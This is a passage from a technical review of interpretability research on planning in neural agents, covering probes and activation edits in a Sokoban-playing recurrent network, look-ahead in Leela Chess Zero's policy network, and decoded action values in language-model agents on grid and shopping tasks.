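0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

A probe with no information about the agent's choices would then reach 90%. If only 30% of the pushes were forced, the probe would have to be right on about 86% of the others to reach the same overall accuracy, which would be much more impressive.

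Researchers could tell these cases apart in two ways. They could use a solver to check, for each push, whether the level would still be solvable if the box left that square in another direction. The probe's accuracy on pushes with such an alternative would show how well it predicts the agent's choices. Researchers could also train a second agent from a different random seed and, on levels both agents solve, use its pushes as a baseline for predicting the first agent's. If the two agents' pushes matched 90% of the time, the level itself would determine most of what the probe predicts.

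A probe on the feed-forward ResNet's activations predicts 80% of the network's box moves fifty steps ahead, although the network recomputes everything from the current board. This suggests that a single pass is enough to work out much of a distant route. The gap of ten percentage points between this probe and the DRC's does not measure what the DRC's memory adds, because each probe predicts the moves of its own network.

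The network still has to do some computation to trace a forced route around the walls. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the regression described earlier without the agent's future moves, predicting the channels from the contents of the board alone. The correlation was below 20% for every channel, which shows that the channels do more than copy the board. This result does not rule out forced routes, because the regression could not trace a corridor.

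The interventions described earlier test whether an edit changes the agent's next action, so they also leave open whether an edit can change a distant one. To test this, researchers could edit the agent's planned route for the last box at the start of the level, then leave the hidden state alone and check which way the agent pushes that box much later. A negative result would be hard to interpret, since the agent often replaces an imposed route with a better one.

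### Long-term and short-term channels

A single map of the board for each direction is not enough to store a long plan. Suppose the agent will push one box right from a certain square in five steps, and another box down from the same square in forty. If both pushes were active in the same set of competing channels, the stronger activation would suppress the weaker one.

The DRC avoids this by keeping later pushes in the long-term channels, where the winner-takes-all mechanism does not apply. Short-term channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels predict moves about ten to fifty steps ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues label 7 of the 20 box-movement channels as long-term, but only 1 of the 10 agent-movement channels. The agent therefore seems to store its distant plans mainly as box routes and to plan its walking later.

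They measured these ranges with the AUC, the probability that a channel is more active on a square where the move will happen than on one where it won't. An uninformative channel has an AUC of 50%. An automatic version of this test found between two and five long-term channels in each of four other networks.

In the example with two boxes, the transfer between channels works as follows:

1. The long-term "down" channel stores the later push and already sends activation to a short-term "down" channel.
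2. The short-term "right" channel blocks this activation as long as the push to the right is still to come.
3. After the agent makes that push, the new observation removes it from the plan.
4. The block disappears, and "down" becomes active in the short-term channel.

The researchers averaged the activations over many such crossings. After the first push, the long-term activation dropped in every direction except up.

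This is better evidence of distant planning than the 90% figure. The network stores both its first action on a square and a later push that conflicts with it, in the right order. A map of the forced routes alone would not contain that order.

### Acting now on a distant consequence

The agent solves some ordinary levels only when given six thinking steps. Without them, it places its first box about four steps too early on these levels, as described earlier. This is the best evidence from ordinary levels that distant consequences affect the agent's present choices. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent goes for a nearby reward before it has planned far enough ahead to detect the harm.

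But how the levels were selected may produce part of the difference. The agent fails on all these levels without thinking steps, and hasty placements may be common in failed episodes for other reasons. Levels that the agent solves only without thinking steps would be a useful control. If the agent with thinking steps placed its first box too early on those levels, early placement would be a sign of failure rather than of too little computation.

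Even without thinking steps, the agent takes more than six steps on average to reach its first box, so it already has some time to compute on the way. The researchers infer that thinking steps not only delay a hasty push but also let the network form a more complete solution, which changes what the agent does afterwards.

Levels that need more thinking steps have longer optimal solutions. This is consistent with the agent needing time to consider distant consequences, but a longer solution also gives it more chances to make an ordinary short-term mistake. Researchers could separate these explanations by using levels whose optimal solutions are equally long but in which the harm from a bad first push appears after 5, 20 or 40 steps.

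The corridor levels that Bush and colleagues built come close to testing planning toward distant goals, because the choice next to the agent stays the same while the box that makes one option fatal is farther away in longer corridors. The agent succeeds in at least half the corridors of length 14, which is good evidence that it acts on a consequence about fourteen squares away. That distance is much shorter than the fifty steps over which the probe can predict pushes.

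### Where the agent's reach ends

DRC(1,1), the version with one layer and one tick per time step, plans mainly for the near term. Its box-direction probe reaches an F1 score of 72.3% on medium levels and predicts distant pushes less well than the probe for DRC(3,3). With thinking steps, this agent too becomes less greedy, placing its first three boxes later and its last one earlier. However, the levels it solves only with more thinking steps are not longer than those it solves with fewer. Extra time seems to correct its near-term mistakes without helping it plan further ahead.

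In the zigzag levels, the agent has to push boxes from the left side of the board through a series of vertical lanes to targets on the right. The route is long but involves almost no choice. Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues found that DRC(3,3) fails on boards larger than 15 × 15, however much extra computation it gets. It pushes the boxes through some of the lanes but does not find the rest of the route.

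Extra computation does not help because the activation representing the route weakens as the route gets longer. In a simplified model, each square passes 90% of its activation to the next, so the fifteenth square receives about 21% of the original activation and the thirtieth about 4%. Running the same update for longer does not change these numbers. If the weights were 1.2 times as large, each square would pass on 108%, and the activation would grow along the route until the network's activation functions capped it.

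The researchers tested this remedy on the zigzag levels and also on the level with a dead-end branch described earlier. The original network solves that level at 20 × 20 but fails at 30 × 30 and 40 × 40, where its routes fade after 10 to 15 squares. With strengthened weights, the network solved the 40 × 40 version.

Taufeeque and colleagues are inconsistent about how much they strengthened the kernels. In the main text, they report scaling the path-extension kernels by a factor of 1.4, but in the appendix they attribute the success to a factor of 1.2. They also show there that with a factor of 1.4 on a 40 × 40 board, the plan gets stuck in a loop and other activations change chaotically. The appendix is more detailed, so 1.2 is probably correct. In it, they also explain that they scaled all the kernels that update the hidden state, and that scaling only those of the path channels worked less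 well.

With either factor, the experiment shows fairly clearly that the limit was a weak signal. The researchers added no new procedure and did not retrain the network, so its learned method for extending and pruning routes already worked over longer distances. The signal was presumably weak because a ten-by-ten board never required a stronger one. The factor of 1.4 suggests that training did not make the signal as strong as possible because a route that hardly fades is also harder to abandon when it is wrong. Even the strengthened network fails on much larger boards, where its routes fade again.

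A long route is only one source of difficulty. On the outside collections, the agent solved 221 of the 486 levels within its original size limits, but only 64 of the 484 that were larger in both dimensions. Many of the larger levels also have more boxes, so stronger activations alone would probably not solve them.

One failure has more to do with coordinating subgoals than with distance. In a level that Taufeeque and colleagues built, the agent endlessly tries to put two boxes on the same target. They compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a classic problem for planning programs that pursue each subgoal separately and undo one while achieving another. Each box's route to the target may be fine on its own, but the two together cannot solve the level, and making the routes longer or stronger does not coordinate them.

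### Look-ahead in a chess network

The policy network of Leela Chess Zero cannot be given extra computation on a position, but researchers can test directly whether a later move affects the present one. Erik Jenner and colleagues reported the first such result for Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using the network without its tree search. They count the player's move as the first, the opponent's reply as the second, and the player's next move as the third.

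#### Selecting the positions

They began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning move and a best line at least three moves long. They then filtered them with Leela and a much weaker network of about 390,000 parameters:

- They discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%.
- They kept it only if Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
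- They also required the weak network to give the opponent's best reply at least 50%, so that the line was predictable.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. The selection favours positions where look-ahead is useful and Leela succeeds. It leaves out positions where Leela finds the winning move in its middle layers but does not choose it in the end. The results therefore show that look-ahead occurs, but not how often Leela relies on it in normal games.

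#### Activation patching

For each puzzle, the researchers created a second position with a small change that made the winning move bad. They generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. They kept those that lowered Leela's probability for the original move below 10% while hardly changing the weak network's output, then chose the one that changed that output least. The change therefore matters for a reason that a simple evaluation of the position tends to miss.

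They then used *activation patching*, running Leela on the original position but replacing the activations on one square after one layer with those from the altered position. If the original activations contain information that Leela needs, the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), should fall.

After layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, averaged only 0.55. So Leela's present move depends on information stored at the square of a move it has not yet made.

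They also traced how the information travels through *attention heads*, the parts of the network that copy information between squares. One head in layer 12 often copies from the third move's square to the first move's square. Removing this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a larger effect than removing the head's 4,095 other connections together.

Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a rook. In puzzles with longer lines, the researchers blocked the heads for the piece that makes the third move from carrying information away from the square where that piece lands. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, so Leela seems to use information about what the piece could do after the third move, as well as the move itself.

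A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. On a network with random weights, similar probes identified the move's destination square only 15% of the time. The 92% result has the same weakness as the prediction of distant pushes in Sokoban, because the researchers had selected positions with a predictable best line. The patching results are stronger evidence because they show that information about the third move affects the first.

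The effects are weaker when the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the reply lands on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The share was 47% before the selection. Leela's look-ahead may therefore work best with sacrifices.

#### How far ahead Leela looks

Diogo Cruz extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. The seventh move is the player's fourth, counting the one it is about to make. Cruz added 2,200 puzzles with seven-move lines and grouped all the puzzles by which moves land on the same square.

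Patching the fifth move's square had a noticeable effect in most groups. For the seventh move, the effect was small, and a probe could predict the move's square only slightly better than it could from a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

The strength of the effect depends on the last three moves in the line. In the table, A, B and C stand for different squares.

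| Squares where the three moves land | What happens | Effect of patching C |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| A, B, C | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| A, C, C | The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | Weak |

The same order appears for the third and fifth moves, and less clearly for the seventh. The head in layer 12 also carries information back from the fifth move, and in some groups from the seventh. Leela therefore seems to reuse a mechanism at different distances, much as the DRC uses the same kernels to extend a route square by square.

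Seven moves in chess and fifty steps in Sokoban are not comparable as planning horizons. Fifty steps in Sokoban include a lot of walking and straight-line pushing, so they may contain only a few real decisions. In chess, an opponent makes every second move and can choose a different reply than the planner expected.

#### Alternative lines

The first experiments followed a single line of play. To test whether Leela considers more than one, Cruz looked for positions in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and, after either move, gave high probabilities to the next two moves. Cruz excluded checkmates and required the two lines to have different important squares. Of about four million puzzles, 609 met these conditions.

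Patching the square of the third move in line B often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of line A, and vice versa. Information about a later move in each line therefore affects the present choice. This is evidence that Leela represents both lines, although the groups in the results Cruz shows were small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each.

It is weaker evidence that Leela compares their outcomes. The probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so anything that lowers B's probability raises A's. Suppose both first moves have a probability of 50%. If patching lowers the network's raw score for B by 1, the probability of A rises to 73%, even though A's raw score has not changed. Two separate pattern detectors could produce this result, and Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A stricter test would change how much line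 B gains, for example from a pawn to a rook, while keeping its moves the same. If Leela compares outcomes, its preference for B should increase with the size of the gain.

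## When probes and decision tests agree and when they conflict

Results from probes and play are easy to combine into one argument: a probe can read values from an agent's hidden state, these values become more accurate as the agent computes, and the agent uses them to choose its actions, so extra computation improves its decisions.

The first premise is only partly true of the Sokoban agent. A probe can decode the critic's estimate almost perfectly, but the value probes did not detect separate values for moves or routes.

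The evidence for the second premise is about plans. The plan probes become more accurate from tick to tick, but the value-probe results come from ordinary play and don't track how the readings change over a series of thinking steps. A network can also have a readable plan without being able to use more thinking time, as is the case for the feed-forward ResNet.

The third premise is true by design for a planner that executes the plan with the best score. The second premise can still fail in such planners, because the predicted cost sometimes keeps falling while fewer plans succeed. Yuan and colleagues found that a learned value was nearly useless for choosing among a robot's candidate actions. For a network without explicit scores, only interventions can test whether it uses the values.

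Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because more accurate values can still put the actions in the wrong order.

### Accuracy and ranking

Suppose action A is worth 5.0 and action B is worth 4.9, and the agent picks the action with the higher decoded value. The table shows three possible readings.

| Reading | A | B | Average error | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
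| Before extra computation | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.9 | B |
| After extra computation | 4.80 | 4.85 | 0.125 | B |
| After extra computation, reverse case | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | A |

In the second row, the extra computation has removed most of the error, but the agent still picks the worse action. In the third row, the values are much less accurate than at the start, but the agent now picks the better action. Both values are too low by roughly the same amount, and an error shared by all actions doesn't change their order. *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019) likewise notes that trained value functions can order actions correctly while their absolute values are far off.

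The *action gap* is the difference in value between the best action and the second-best. As with the candidate costs earlier, errors smaller than half the gap cannot reverse the order. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses this condition to bound the effect of errors in an agent's scores. Here the gap is 0.1, so the right choice is guaranteed only if every error is below 0.05. The largest error in the second row is 0.20, so that row has no such guarantee.

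Small gaps are common. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) reports an average gap of only 0.04 in its experiments, so minor changes in the values could change the chosen action. The experiments in *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) indicate that the gap's size strongly affects how well agents play when they choose actions by approximate values.

More accurate decoded values still lower the maximum loss. An agent that picks the highest decoded value loses at most twice the largest error on that choice. This limit falls from 2.0 in the first row to 0.4 in the second, although the actual loss is 0.1 in both. To predict the decision gain, researchers should therefore measure how often the decoded order is right, and give more weight to pairs with large gaps in value.

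### Forgotten puzzles in Leela

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, by Elias Sandmann and colleagues, describes how a correct solution can appear partway through the calculation in Leela's policy network and then disappear.

Each of Leela's layers adds its results to a running representation of the 64 squares and then rescales it. To read the network's move preference after a given layer, Sandmann and colleagues set the contributions of all later layers to zero but keep their rescaling. They pass the result to the network's own policy output, which turns it into probabilities for the legal moves. The method extends the *logit lens*, a technique for language models. They do not train a new decoder because one that had learned to reproduce the final move would hide the disagreements they are looking for.

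In a tournament, the policy from the second-to-last layer of Leela's network has a rating of 1,670, and the full network has 2,268. A difference of about 600 points corresponds to a score of roughly 97% in a direct match, so the last layer greatly improves Leela's play on average.

A *forgotten puzzle* is one that the policy from an earlier layer solves and the final policy doesn't. The final policy solves 88.6% of 10,000 chess puzzles. The reported figures imply that about 450 of the 1,140 failures are forgotten puzzles. Some of these may have been solved by chance, since any of fifteen earlier policies could solve each puzzle.

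To study cases where look-ahead matters, the researchers applied the same filters as Jenner and colleagues to a larger collection. They found 23,601 solved and 8,648 forgotten puzzles. In the forgotten set, 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases. Almost half the solutions end in checkmate.

Leela's look-ahead still works on these puzzles. In 2,068 of them, the network showed clear signs of look-ahead and its second-to-last layer ranked the right move first. Cutting the single connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of these cases. Cutting the strongest other connection in the same attention head did so in 5.8%, so luck cannot explain all the early solutions.

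#### Evidence that cautious preferences override the solution

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe moves, which is sensible in most games but wrong when a sacrifice wins. They used Stockfish 8, an older chess engine with a hand-written evaluation, to measure king safety and threats, and calculated how much each layer's preferred moves change these measures on average. The late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

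Next, they used positions from ordinary computer games to calculate which change in the activations would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. Adding this change at the second-to-last layer raised the solve rate on the 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, measured on puzzles they had not used to choose the strength of the change. With the strength that worked best on all the puzzles, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. It also solved 71.7% of the puzzles in the separate forgotten set. Random changes of the same size helped much less.

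The 71.7% figure counts only gains, because the unedited network failed every puzzle in that set. With the edit, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the edit does more than recover solutions a layer had already found. It probably makes the network play bold moves more often in general, and bold moves are correct more often in puzzles than in normal games.

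Edits near the start of the network give better evidence of an override. One such edit recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. The right move's probability changed little in the middle layers, and about three quarters of its gain in log odds arose in the final layer. The edit therefore worked mainly by weakening the final layer's override of the solution. Forgotten puzzles also occur in four other Leela networks, but the researchers tested the cause in only one and do not yet know how its weights implement the preference for safety.

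#### Whether training asked for the wrong move

Leela's policy is trained to match the results of a tree search, not to solve puzzles, so the final layer might be doing what its training rewarded. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from the training procedure on every forgotten puzzle, with the original settings. The right move received an average of 93.1% of the search's visits, and it received the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. These visit shares are the training target, and the second-to-last layer is closer to them than the final layer is in 77.5% of the puzzles.

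This answers the objection for the individual positions, but training minimises the average error over all positions, and these puzzles probably never occurred in training. From the second-to-last layer to the last, the standard training error rises from 1.72 to 2.22 nats on forgotten puzzles but falls from 1.03 to 0.52 nats on solved ones. A contrast was likely because the researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the final policy succeeded. Still, training can easily preserve a preference that hurts on rare sacrifices if it helps on common positions.

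#### More layers and more search

Extra computation, in the form of search, corrects the first move in most forgotten puzzles. The table shows how often the full engine plays the right first move in these puzzles when its move probabilities come from the final layer and when they come from the second-to-last.

| Search budget (nodes) | Final layer | Second-to-last layer |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
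| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

On these puzzles, the final layer makes the decision worse, while search improves it. On the solved puzzles, the final layer gives the better move probabilities, but its advantage almost disappears after 32 nodes of search.

The search succeeds because Leela's value output rises once the right move is on the board. Its average estimate of the chance of winning is 21.6% in the puzzle position and 75.6% after the solution. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the estimate is higher after the right move than after the policy's move. These estimates come from running the network again on each new position, so they do not show that its activations already contained the values when it processed the original puzzle position.

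### Plans before and after written reasoning

Language-model agents can spend extra computation by writing out their reasoning before they act. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model saw the whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square, one move at a time.

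The researchers trained small networks to predict the agent's next ten actions from its activations either just before or just after it reasoned. Each network predicts all ten actions at once, so it cannot use its earlier predictions to guess the later ones. The version that worked best overall predicted the next action correctly 41.5% of the time from the activations before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time from those after it. For the first five actions together, the activations from before the reasoning gave the better accuracy, 7.3%.

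Random guessing among four directions would get five actions in a row right 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is easy to beat. In an open grid, a decoder that chose at random between the two directions leading toward the goal would get the next action right about half the time, and five in a row about 3% of the time. The evidence for a stored plan of several moves is therefore modest.

These figures compare decoded plans with the actions the agent took, whether good or bad. The rise from 41.5% to 66.5% means the choice becomes easier to decode as the model writes. To test whether the choice also improves, one would have to compare it with the action the same model takes without reasoning.

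Arghal and colleagues also decoded the model's map of the grid and calculated the best moves on it. On average, 82.5% of the model's actions were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% on the real grid. Of the actions that were not optimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. They take this to suggest that many mistakes come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

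That reading needs a control, because two of the four directions are often optimal on a map and a wrong action can therefore fit a wrong map by chance. Repeating the calculation with maps that contain the same number of random errors would show how often this happens.

The accuracy of the decoded map also fell during reasoning, from about 75% to 60%, while the next action became easier to predict. Whether reasoning appears to improve the model's internal state therefore depends on whether the probe is for the map or the action. In preliminary interventions, the researchers replaced activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. Replacing a single layer's activations at the positions where they had read the map had no effect on the action. Replacing all layers' activations at once changed the action, but only at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer.

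### Values that do not determine the choice

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares action values decoded from language-model agents with the agents' choices. The agents used GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In the Grid task, the agent looks for a goal on a 5 × 5 board but sees only the four neighbouring squares. In the WebShop task, it searches a simulated shop for a product that matches a description.

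Value means something different in each task. In Grid, the better move is the one with the shorter remaining path on the part of the map the agent has seen. In WebShop, a product's value is the average reward from 40 runs in which the agent continues after clicking on it. The table shows how often the agent's preferred action and the decoded ranking were right.

| Task and model | Both right | Only the agent | Only the probe | Both wrong |
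|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6% | 1.8% | 58.3% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 0.1% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0% | 0.2% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 40.4% | 8.3% | 43.9% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 12.7% | 39.8% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 40.4% | 9.5% | 39.8% | 10.3% |

If each WebShop case is a choice between two products, the agent and the probe agree when both are right or both are wrong. They agree in 48%, 48% and 51% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. The probe is right at least 80% of the time, so its readings contain good information about the products, but the agents' choices are almost unrelated to them.

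The Grid result is harder to interpret because the probe might compute the correct ranking from the map, even if the model never did. The ranking depends only on the known map and the goal, and Luo and colleagues could decode the map very accurately. The probe does get the right answer for moves that require a detour around an obstacle, where their straight-line baseline rule fails. But on such a small board, a slightly better rule might handle many detours.

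#### Editing the decoded values

Luo and colleagues first edited the activations in the direction that the probe reads. This had weak and inconsistent effects on the agents' preferences. They then developed *Natural Value Transport*, which learns how activations differ between cases in which the action values differ. In Grid, for example, they compared matching observations in which one square was either blocked or free. If Δv is the change in the action values and Δh the change in the activations, they look for a matrix B such that

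Δh ≈ BΔv

The edits add Bδv to the activations to change the values by a chosen amount δv. They shifted the agents' preferences more reliably, especially in the later layers.

A failed edit along the probe's direction doesn't prove that a network ignores the decoded quantity, since a different edit may succeed. But that edit's success wouldn't prove that the network uses the quantity either. In Grid, for example, an edit learned from blocked and free squares might make the agent act as if a square were blocked without changing any internal value.

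In a final test, the probe picked the better action and the edit pushed the agent toward it. With Qwen 32B, this raised the average WebShop reward from 0.358 to 0.452, so the decoded ranking was good enough to improve the agent's decisions. But because the researchers used the ranking to steer the agent, the gain doesn't show that the agent normally uses it to choose.

### A joint experiment

None of these studies follows action values, choices and outcomes together while an agent computes for longer. An experiment that did so could work as follows:

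1. The researchers save positions in which the agent has two plausible actions, A and B. As in the earlier tests of decision gain, they force each action from the same saved position and hidden state, and average the returns to get the true difference in value.
2. They train a probe on separate levels to predict this difference from the hidden state.
3. They return to the saved positions and give the agent different numbers of thinking steps. After each number, they record the decoded difference and the action it would choose.
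4. They check whether changes in the decoded difference predict changes in the choice, and whether the new choices have higher true values.
5. They edit the hidden state to reverse the decoded difference and see whether the choice reverses too. Random edits of the same size serve as a control.

In this invented example, A is truly worth 0.5 more than B:

| Thinking steps | Decoded value of A minus B | Choice |
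|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | B |
| 2 | −0.1 | B |
| 4 | +0.2 | A |
| 6 | +0.3 | A |

The choice changes when the decoded difference changes sign, and the agent gains 0.5. One such case could be a coincidence, but the same pattern over hundreds of positions would be good evidence that the decoded difference and the choice are connected. They might still share a cause, since a longer route could both raise the decoded value and lead directly to the new action. If the researchers set the difference to −0.3 after six steps and the agent goes back to B, the evidence for a causal link is much stronger.

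Researchers have already done parts of this on different systems.

| System | What they read | Effect of more computation | Effect of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent | Plans and the critic's estimate | Solves more levels | Plan edits often redirect boxes |
| Leela | Move preference after each layer | On forgotten puzzles, the last layer hurts and search helps | Reducing caution restores most solutions |
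| GPT-OSS-20B on fully visible grids | Maps and plans | Next action becomes easier to read | Single-layer edits fail |
| Language-model agents in Grid and WebShop | Differences in action value | Not part of the comparison | Depends on the type of edit |
| Trajectory optimisers | The planner's own score | Score improves, success may fall | Not needed, since the planner chooses by its score |

The work on trajectory optimisers comes closest to the full experiment, because Tian et al. recorded the score and executed the plan after every refinement. The work on the Sokoban agent mainly still lacks a probe for the difference in value between two actions. The rest of the method already exists, since Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. have shown that edits can change the agent's route.

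The experiment has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the decoded ranking and the decisions improve with more computation.

| Decoded ranking | Decisions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Improve | The agent may be choosing by these values |
| Improves | Do not improve | The agent ignores the values, or something else outweighs them |
| Does not improve | Improve | The computation helps in another way, or the probe misses the values |
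| Does not improve | Do not improve | The computation does nothing useful, or the test leaves no room for improvement |

If extra computation improves both probe accuracy and decisions, researchers can edit the agent's internal values to test whether the better values lead to the better decisions. If the agent's choice follows the edited values, they do for that agent and those positions. If it doesn't, the values may be a by-product of a better plan, although a different kind of edit could still change the choice.

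If only the ranking improves, the edit can help show whether the agent ignores the values or has another preference that outweighs them. An agent that ignores the values should not respond to the edit. If another preference outweighs them, the agent should respond once the edit is strong enough, and a weaker edit should be enough when the researchers weaken that preference. Leela's forgotten puzzles look like the second case, though what improves there is a preference for a move, not a value.

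The Sokoban agent currently seems to fit the third row best, since thinking steps help it solve more levels but value probes have found nothing that ranks its routes. However, those probes were badly suited to finding values for individual routes, as discussed earlier.

If neither improves, the researchers should first check how often the agent already chooses the best action, since those decisions cannot be improved.
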